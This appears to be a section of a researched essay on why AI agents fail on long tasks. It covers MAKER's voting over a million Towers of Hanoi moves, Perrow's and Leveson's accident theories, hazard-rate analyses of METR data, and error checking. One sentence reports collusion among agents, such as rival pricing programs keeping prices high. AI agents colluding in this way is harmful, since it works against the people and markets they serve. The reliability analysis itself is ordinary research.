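A run of s steps succeeds if the voting at every step picks the right move, which has probability P^s. If p is 99%, the odds of picking the right move are 99 to 1 when the required lead is one vote, and each additional vote of lead multiplies those odds by 99. The table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead k | Odds that one vote is right | Chance of a flawless run |
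|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 99% |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion to 1 | 99.99% |

With k = 3, the system would make about one wrong decision per million steps, which is too many for a task of just over a million steps. Requiring one more vote lowers the expected number of wrong decisions to about 0.01.

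This is also why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. A task 99 times as long, with more than 100 million steps, needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same chance of success, and each further multiplication by 99 adds one more vote. Total computation grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps. The votes on each step can run in parallel, so a larger lead adds little waiting time.

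The number of votes needed depends much more on the model's quality. The average is about k/(2p − 1) votes per step, which gives these requirements for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

| Per-step success rate | Required lead k | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Better models and error correction thus complement each other. Voting can turn a mediocre model into a reliable system, but a model that is right 60% of the time needs about 70 times as many votes as one that is right 99.9% of the time.

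Voting also works far better when each agent handles only a small piece of the task. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct. A vote would almost never include two correct attempts to outvote the others, and reaching the same reliability would cost more than 10,000 times as much. In the formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. Cheap error correction therefore requires splitting the task into small pieces, even though this creates a million hand-offs.

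### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates for several models on random samples of moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, made the fewest errors, but the small and cheap gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected total cost of the proprietary models. Error rates changed little as the number of disks grew. For gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of success.

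The researchers also checked whether the model tended to fail on the same moves. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs. That was encouraging, but 10,000 moves are too few to reveal a problem that affects one move in a million.

In the full run, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three million valid answers from the model, and nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting. After that, the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts.

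Move 10,241 was an exception, taking 18 rounds, far more than any other move. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. It then placed disk 13 on that peg, on top of much smaller disks. Two versions of this mistake had the same move but recorded the resulting positions differently, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. If the model had recorded the positions the same way each time, the two would have counted as one stronger candidate against the right answer. When the researchers later drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing.

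Other moves were also harder than average. If errors had been randomly distributed across moves, the first two answers would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The researchers counted many more such moves when they let the model write long answers and used software to repair bad formatting. The number fell when they discarded long or badly formatted answers instead. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they were concentrated on particular moves, where they could have changed the result of a vote. The average error rate therefore matters less for a long chain than the few steps where errors cluster.

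### When voting works

A short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, so it is an odd task to give a language model. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how far a model's reliability could scale, and the puzzle lets them check every step. The more serious limitation is that they gave the model the strategy, so the experiment shows that a model can apply a known strategy a million times but doesn't test whether it can find one.

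MAKER depends on someone dividing the task into steps in advance. It also needs a complete description of the current situation that is short enough to pass from one agent to the next. Currency conversion at the Dublin importer meets both conditions, since an agent needs only the amount, the currency and the date. METR's example of debugging a complex system meets neither, because the next step may depend on anything the agent has learned so far.

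Meyerson and colleagues have taken a first step towards tasks without a ready-made plan. In a more general version of their system, some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and further agents solve the pieces and combine the results. They tested it on multiplying two five-digit numbers, which is hard for language models without a calculator, and its score rose to 100% as the researchers required more votes. On six-digit numbers it reached 95%. Multiplication still has clear sub-tasks and a single correct answer, whereas two good plans for a research project would rarely match word for word. For such projects, the system would need a reliable way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

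Above all, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one at every step; otherwise, voting makes matters worse. Suppose the importer's reading agent misreads "kr" on the Gothenburg invoice as Danish kroner 70% of the time. A single reading is right 30% of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three is right only about 7% of the time, and requiring a lead of four cuts this to 3%. A chain can average 99% success per step and still contain a few steps like this, and one is enough to make it fail. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, so that the same error doesn't affect every answer. Such changes help only if different models don't share the same mistake, which research on correlated errors gives reason to doubt.

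Unlike repairing mistakes afterwards, voting can protect steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money, because the agents vote on a proposed action before it is taken. But voting checks each step only against that step's own instructions. It wouldn't have stopped the importer's double payment, because a hundred copies of the ledger agent would all have voted for the second order.

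## The view that accidents come from interactions between working parts

The logs of the importer's double payment show no faulty step. Researchers in system safety, who work mostly on nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, have long studied accidents like it. Many of them think a system can be dangerous even when its parts are reliable. If they are right, some accidents will still happen even if agents become more accurate and vote more often. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known version of this view in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The engineer Nancy Leveson accepts much of it but explains accidents as failures of control.

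### Perrow's theory

Perrow assumes that anything in a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators. Engineers know this and add safeguards such as alarms and backups. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and get past safeguards that would have stopped each one alone. Perrow explains in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that the danger depends on interactive complexity and tight coupling.

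Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see or predict. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can show up far from its source. Perrow calls an assembly line "linear" because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't be delayed or reordered, and operators have only the substitutes that designers provided in advance.

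| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

A university has many unpredictable interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision, while a nuclear plant may not have time for such corrections. Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it follows from a system's own structure, even if it is rare. Better parts make small failures less common but never eliminate them, and nobody can examine every combination of failures in advance. A system with only 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of failures and 4,845 possible groups of four.

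The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, involved four failures. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed while the reactor was still losing cooling water through it. Steam in the system also made the water level look too high, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as their training required.

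More than half of the core melted. Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong; otherwise the reactor might have lost its whole core.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should control a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control because failures spread fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of faults. A team of agents has much the same problem, since the worker agents see only their own parts and the coordinating agent may see only summaries.

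### Leveson's account and the Mars Polar Lander

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that Perrow and his critics both assume that accidents begin with something failing. They distinguish reliability (the probability that a part meets its specification) from safety (freedom from unacceptable losses). For example, a factory can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours.

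One of their main examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, reconstructs what probably happened. The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground. Each leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing or the craft might tip over. Unfolding the legs typically produced a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two consecutive positive readings, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count as a touchdown.

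The software never cleared that record. At 40 metres, where it was supposed to start using the sensors, it first checked whether any of them was stuck on "touchdown". The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed. The software then accepted the old record as a real touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The board had little doubt that this happened, but couldn't confirm it because the lander sent no data during the descent. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, and both times this produced a signal that would have stopped the engines.

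Engineers had known about the false signals. The requirements for the whole lander barred the software from using the sensor data until just above the surface, but didn't include the reason. JPL's board found that this requirement was left out of the software's own specification. As a result, the programmers may have seen no need to clear the record, and nobody tested for the problem. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed premature shutdown as a possible failure, but the software description they received reassured them.

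Leveson and colleagues conclude that the legs, engines and software all performed as specified. For the software, this is true only of its own specification, since it broke the requirement for the whole lander. One could also call the loss an error along a chain, because a crucial sentence was left out in a hand-off. Either way, testing each part against its own specification could not have revealed the problem.

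Leveson argues that designers should begin with the conditions that must always hold, which she calls safety constraints, such as that the engines must run until the lander is on the ground. A controller, which can be a person or a program, enforces each constraint using its own model of what is happening. Accidents often occur when that model is wrong, or when two controllers issue conflicting commands or each assume that the other is acting. The lander's software wrongly modeled the craft as having already landed.

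The importer's double payment also fits this account. Each invoice should be paid only once, but no agent is responsible for enforcing that constraint. The ledger agent's model is wrong because the agent doesn't learn of a payment until the bank confirms it. If the payment agent marked the invoice "payment sent" on Friday, the ledger agent wouldn't order a second payment, even if neither agent were any more accurate.

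### How safeguards can cause accidents

In MAKER and in von Neumann's theory, extra copies reduce errors. Perrow and Leveson point out that every backup or checker is also a part that can interact with the rest in new ways. Adding one checker to a system of ten parts creates ten new pairs that might interact.

A backup can also fail for the same reason as the original. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its main and backup guidance computers both received the same unexpected number and shut themselves down, as their designers intended. The rocket veered off course and exploded. The calculation that caused the shutdown wasn't necessary after take-off. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two computers at once, but this flaw was in the design that both computers shared.

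Some precautions create the conditions for an accident. The Mars lander's software started reading its leg sensors long before landing to keep the processor's workload steady, a lesson from earlier missions. If it had waited until 40 metres, it would never have read the false signals. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues report that before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, managers were more willing to launch in cold weather because a second rubber seal backed up the first, but both seals failed.

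Safeguards can also hide faults. The psychologist James Reason argued that layers of defences protect a system against single failures but make it opaque to the people who run it. The importer's system repairs missing digits. Unless someone counts these repairs, the staff may not learn that the reading agent often drops digits until the bank's software fails to catch a missing one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied why adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. One cause can disable several guards at once, each guard may rely on the others to stay alert, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's argument shows only that managers should choose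 the number of guards carefully, since more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

Leveson and colleagues argue that redundancy protects against random failures of single parts in loosely coupled systems, but not against design errors. MAKER fits this pattern, since voting removed its model's scattered errors but would have confirmed any mistake the model usually made. Leveson and colleagues generally prefer simplifying a system, such as by removing a hazard or separating parts that don't need to affect each other.

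### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. According to a first-hand account in *Organizing for Reliability*, the project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson. The researchers started by asking why organisations that seemed likely to fail had not.

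These researchers concluded that people and culture can make a hazardous system safe. In the organisations they studied, staff look constantly for signs of trouble, distrust simple explanations and learn from near misses. During a crisis, the people who know most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. The researchers also regard redundancy as a strength. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control of the settings for the cables that catch the planes.

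Sagan compared the two schools by applying both to accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Safety often lost out to the interests of particular groups, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lessons. But Leveson and colleagues point out that, because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, the many near misses could show either that the world has been lucky or that the defences work well.

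Leveson and colleagues are also sceptical of the lessons from aircraft carriers. Researchers who study only organisations with good safety records can't tell which habits produced those records. Air traffic control isn't tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A sailor can stop a carrier landing because the plane can nearly always fly on safely over open sea. But at busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway.

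The organisations in these studies also used stable technology that they understood almost completely. Companies that run AI agents, by contrast, rely on models that developers replace every few months and nobody can fully explain. The design lessons seem easier to apply to AI agents than the culture. A company can build in delays and give an agent a way to stop, but it has to check that stopping is safe, because an agent that halts halfway through a payment run may leave the accounts in a worse state than one that finishes.

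### Is the theory testable?

Perrow's chart predicts more accidents in complex, tightly coupled industries, but Leveson and colleagues find that accident records often don't match the prediction. Commercial aviation has very few accidents even though the chart places it among the most dangerous industries, while mining has historically been very dangerous despite its safer position. They blame vague definitions and Perrow's habit of classifying whole industries, when two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have judged some systems complex or tightly coupled partly because they had many accidents. If he did, accident rates can't be independent evidence for the theory.

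The theory can also explain an absence of disasters. Perrow argues that a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide, such as a toxic leak, the wrong wind and a crowd nearby. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the 1984 release at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, but the other conditions were missing each time. This explanation is plausible, but it means that neither a disaster nor its absence counts against the theory.

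Perrow acknowledges that most accidents come from ordinary, preventable failures. He excludes Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill from his theory because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* presented the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, as the quintessential normal accident of its time. When 2000 arrived, many small failures occurred, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credited the repairs made beforehand but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

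Perrow cites a more direct test, a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. Leveson and colleagues also accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but they reject the claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. Engineers can often choose a simpler or more loosely coupled design, although it may be less efficient.

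### What changes when the parts are AI agents

Unlike the pumps at Three Mile Island, AI agents have goals, which may have been set by different owners. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use goals to sort failures into three groups. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when rival sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. An agent that serves its owner perfectly can still conflict with another owner's agent. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers still test AI systems in isolation, and that errors acceptable in one agent could compound across a network.

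In 2025, the Gradient Institute, the Australian research group that produced both reports by Reid and colleagues, studied agents within a single organisation. Reid and colleagues identified six ways in which teams of these agents fail, two of which weaken the case for adding checkers. Agents built on similar models may share the same weaknesses, and agents may reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently. A company that adds a checking agent may therefore add another part to the system without getting an independent check. Agents can also make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do, much like Leveson's controllers with faulty models.

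Leveson's method needs someone with the power to enforce the safety constraints. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consider who has that power. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, each company controls only its own agents and depends on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. The Dublin importer could fix its double payments in an afternoon, but the importer would have needed a supplier's help if the second order had come from that supplier's agent.

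Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, considers agents that act as controllers themselves. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal that agents should be the first to deal with faults in a company's software and should call a person only when they get stuck. A controller that can handle many kinds of trouble has to be complex, which makes its own behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein expects agents to fix many faults, but warns that when they can't fix one, they may keep attempting repairs that make things worse. The people who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes. This is a forecast, but it closely resembles Perrow's account of safeguards that confuse the people in charge.

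All four works are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they happen. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on teams of agents in businesses, cites a study of 15 risks that arise when agents interact. The study found that these problems occurred with "non-trivial frequency" and that existing safeguards on individual agents didn't prevent them.

### What this view predicts

If models almost never got a step wrong, long tasks would nearly always succeed under the product rule, and voting would have little left to correct. But if accidents also come from interactions, some would still happen. As models improve, investigators should then find that a growing share of incidents involve no wrong step. Tests of individual agents would also become a poorer guide to the whole system's safety.

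The view also predicts that two systems with the same agents, the same number of steps and the same per-step success rate can have very different accident rates. The tightly coupled one should have more accidents, a difference that p^n and MAKER's voting formula miss because neither includes coupling. Extra checkers should help at first, then help less or even do harm as they add interactions of their own. Slowing a system down can make it safer without improving any of its parts. If the importer's ledger agent waited until Tuesday before reissuing an unpaid order, the bank's confirmation would arrive first and the supplier would be paid only once.

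## Does the risk of failure rise, fall or stay level during a task?

After an agent has worked correctly for five hours, its risk of failing in the sixth hour could be higher than, lower than or the same as it was in the first. The half-life model assumes that the risk stays level. If it doesn't, performance on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones, and estimates of how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time can be far off.

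The answer also affects how to run an agent. If the risk rises, it makes sense to stop partway, check the work and let a fresh agent continue from there. If the risk falls, it makes sense to check the work near the start and then leave the agent alone. The risk could plausibly rise because an agent's record of its own work gets longer and may fill with mistakes. It could also fall, because much of a task's difficulty may lie in understanding it and choosing an approach.

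### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of mind

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, lets the hazard rate change over time. Its formula is (1/2)^((t/h)^a), where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and a is the shape parameter. When a is 1, this is the half-life model, (1/2)^(t/h), and the hazard rate stays level. The hazard rate rises during the task if a is above 1, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and falls if a is below 1, as it does for products whose hidden defects show up early. When a is 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate one hour in.

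In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. The shape was mostly around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. Ord responded in February with *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which abandoned the constant hazard rate. Ord was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

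The shape parameter barely changed as models improved. Progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate by the same proportion throughout a task. The lower shape parameter for people fits their record on 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20% of these tasks, close to the 22% that a shape of 0.37 predicts and well above the half-life model's prediction of about 6%.

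The table compares two agents with the same 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant rate (shape 1) | Falling rate (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

An agent with a 50% horizon of h has a 99% chance of success on a task of length t when (t/h)^a = ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 0.0145. If h is 10 hours, a shape of a = 1, which is the constant hazard rate of the half-life model, gives t = 0.0145 × 10 hours, or 8.7 minutes. A shape of 0.6, which is a falling hazard rate, gives t = 0.0145^(1/0.6) × 10 hours, or about 31 seconds. For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. A business that needs high reliability would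 then have to limit the agent to shorter tasks than the half-life model suggests.

Nobody has measured that figure of 31 seconds. METR's own curve also has two adjustable numbers, and it fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's, so 31 seconds under the first would be about 10 minutes under the second. Ord thought the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering how well each curve fitted, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Such extrapolation can go badly wrong. For a person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the Weibull curve with the human shape implies a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds.

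### How a mix of tasks can imitate a falling risk

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks, at every length, are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate is constant within each kind. Overall, the agent completes about 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. In these totals, the risk of failure appears to fall from 25% in the first hour to under 1% in the tenth, but only because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and almost all the remaining successes are easy tasks.

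Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have known about the effect for decades. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculated how much it weakens the Weibull result. If every task has the same shape and tasks differ only in how large their risk is, a fitted shape of 0.6 for the whole collection is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task. Mixing tasks can only lower the fitted shape, so the risk during a task could be falling, level or rising, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

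Results from METR suggest that difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length. In six runs per task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and never solved another third. If it had an even chance on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length.

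Even if the objection is right, the fitted curve can still predict what share of ten-minute tasks an agent will complete, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. But it can't show whether the sixth hour of a particular task is riskier than the first. The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. If the Dublin importer's agents always succeed on plain invoices and always fail on credit notes, shorter tasks won't help, and the importer should send the credit notes to a person.

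### What repeated runs can and can't show

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task. An agent that succeeds half the time overall has a pass^2 of 25% if it has an even chance on every task, but 50% if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a test of agents that deal with users. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was only 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

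Zhao used the same idea to look for changes in risk. Succeeding twice at a task is like succeeding once at a task with twice the total risk, where total risk means the hazard rate added up over the whole task. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling a task's length doubles its total risk, so an agent's pass^2 (its chance of succeeding twice) on two-hour tasks should equal its single-run success rate on four-hour tasks. The two rates match at less than four hours if the hazard rate rises during a task, and at more than four hours if it falls. With a shape parameter of 0.6, they match at a little over six hours.

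Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. In the original data, results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, under review in late 2026, that used a different method and found shapes above 1 in METR's data.

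The apparent rise calls for caution for two reasons. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which makes their outcomes agree more often and can look like a rising risk. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the first two hours of a four-hour task are like a two-hour task. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the first minute, for example because they come with more files to read. Each METR task has a single length and is scored only at the end. Zhao proves that such scores can't show whether the assumption holds unless they contradict it, as they would if an agent did better on longer tasks. As long as success declines with length, a single survival curve can fit the results, whatever happened in the early steps.

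### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao tested the assumption by giving models identical steps in a short task and a longer one. The prompt contained a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model had to multiply its latest result by the next number on one list and add the next number on the other. A program checked every result.

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 of these chains, each eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task went on to step 48. The longer version lowered accuracy on 65 chains, raised it on 17 and made no difference on 18. Further comparisons on new chains gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhao also tested a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 48 and 96 steps, and the gap on the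 first 48 steps was 31.5 points.

Much of the effect came from the longer input. A chain of 48 steps needs lists twice as long, so Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the long lists while asking for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more results had no clear effect on this model. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the gap, and asking for more results also contributed. The experiment doesn't show why longer lists lowered accuracy. The models may have had trouble finding the right entry, or they may have made more mistakes in the longer reasoning that came with the longer lists.

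Risk also rose within the long runs. If the hazard rate were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the share of runs that completed all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that prediction. This comparison uses two points in the same run, so it doesn't depend on short and long tasks being alike. It shows that the risk rose on some chains, though not necessarily on most.

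When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate dropped back to the level of the short task. This supports breaking up long work, provided that something can verify the result at the break. Both models tested were fairly small and worked on a puzzle without tools, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to agents doing office work.

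### Models that see their own mistakes

A model's earlier errors can also raise its risk of making new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count again as a new one.

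All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy declined over later turns. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the invented history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors in the history grew, their accuracy fell, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

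Reasoning models avoided this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers, which weakens their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Another is that the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each answer afresh.

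Cutting the history to the last few turns helped models without this kind of reasoning. As with MAKER, which shows each agent only the previous move, this works only when the latest result is all the model needs. Telling models to recheck their earlier work worked less well, because the checks filled up the context window and the models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Zhao's models also reasoned before answering but still did worse on the longer task. Reasoning seems to remove one cause of rising risk, but not the difficulty of longer input.

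Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They warn that deciding whether a step was wrong on such tasks is partly a matter of judgement.

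### A study of longer and more varied work

Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with openly available weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long they take a person, from five minutes or less to at least two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on the short tasks, 59.8% on the medium ones, 50.5% on the long ones and 52.1% on the longest.

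Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, but their figures only partly support this. They assume that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks have four times as many. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. A constant error rate would then predict 33% on the long tasks, but the model completed only 22.2%. The same calculation for all ten models shows that six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones.

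When task length is measured by how long people take, the results point even more clearly the other way, towards a falling risk. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, so with a constant hazard rate, average success on the long tasks would be 36% or less. The models achieved 50.5%. However, a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same result.

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. The average score for software tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. For document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight actions, so the agent had few chances to go wrong. The hazard rate per minute of human work can therefore differ greatly from the rate per step.

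Many of the extra failures on long tasks came early. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first sub-task in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest. These failures fit Zhao's finding at least as well as Khanal and colleagues' interpretation that one error leads to others. They suggest that the opening of a long task can be harder than a short task, and an agent that never finishes the first sub-task may not have got far enough to accumulate many errors.

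Other failures came later. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts switching between tools without any apparent plan. They detected one in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, typically starting around step 17. This would be consistent with a risk that grows during a task. But the two models with the most meltdowns also had the best scores on the longest tasks, and the detector flags any sudden increase in the variety of tool use, so some of these episodes may have been ambitious attempts rather than breakdowns.

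### What would settle the question

Measurements of whole tasks haven't shown that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, and the clearest evidence of a rise comes from puzzles. To settle the question for practical work, researchers would need to compare tasks that start the same way but differ in length, checking at a fixed point whether each run is still correct. The Dublin importer could give its agents the same 20 invoices twice, once as a complete job and once as the first 20 of 200, and compare the errors on those 20. If the agents made more errors in the longer job, the cause would have to be its length or the extra material that came with it. Comparing errors in the first and second halves of the 200, with the invoices in random order, would show whether the risk also rises during the job.

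Evaluators who already repeat their runs could add such checks with little extra work. Running every task at both lengths gives the most precise comparison, but it isn't essential. In two of the experiments, Zhao randomly split the chains into halves and used only the short version of one half and only the long version of the other. The harm from length still showed up in all 200 random splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of the other.

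Judging unfinished work is the harder part. A program can check a running total or a ledger entry at any point, but two good programmers halfway through repairing the same system may have written very different code. For such work, evaluators would first need a reliable way to tell whether an agent is still on course.

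## Are errors noticed, and are they independent?

Voting worked for MAKER over a million steps partly because its model's errors were scattered. In two trial runs, the model got no move wrong both times. Error correction generally requires that something notice an error before later steps use the result, and that the checkers not all miss the same errors. An agent's accuracy per step doesn't show whether either condition holds, so two equally accurate agents can perform very differently on long tasks.

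### The arithmetic of checking

Let e be the probability that a step goes wrong, and r the probability that someone or something catches and repairs the error before it does harm. The harmful error rate is then e × (1 − r). If e is 1% and r is 90%, the harmful rate is 0.1%, so an agent that is 99% accurate makes harmful errors as often as one that is 99.9% accurate but has none of its errors repaired.

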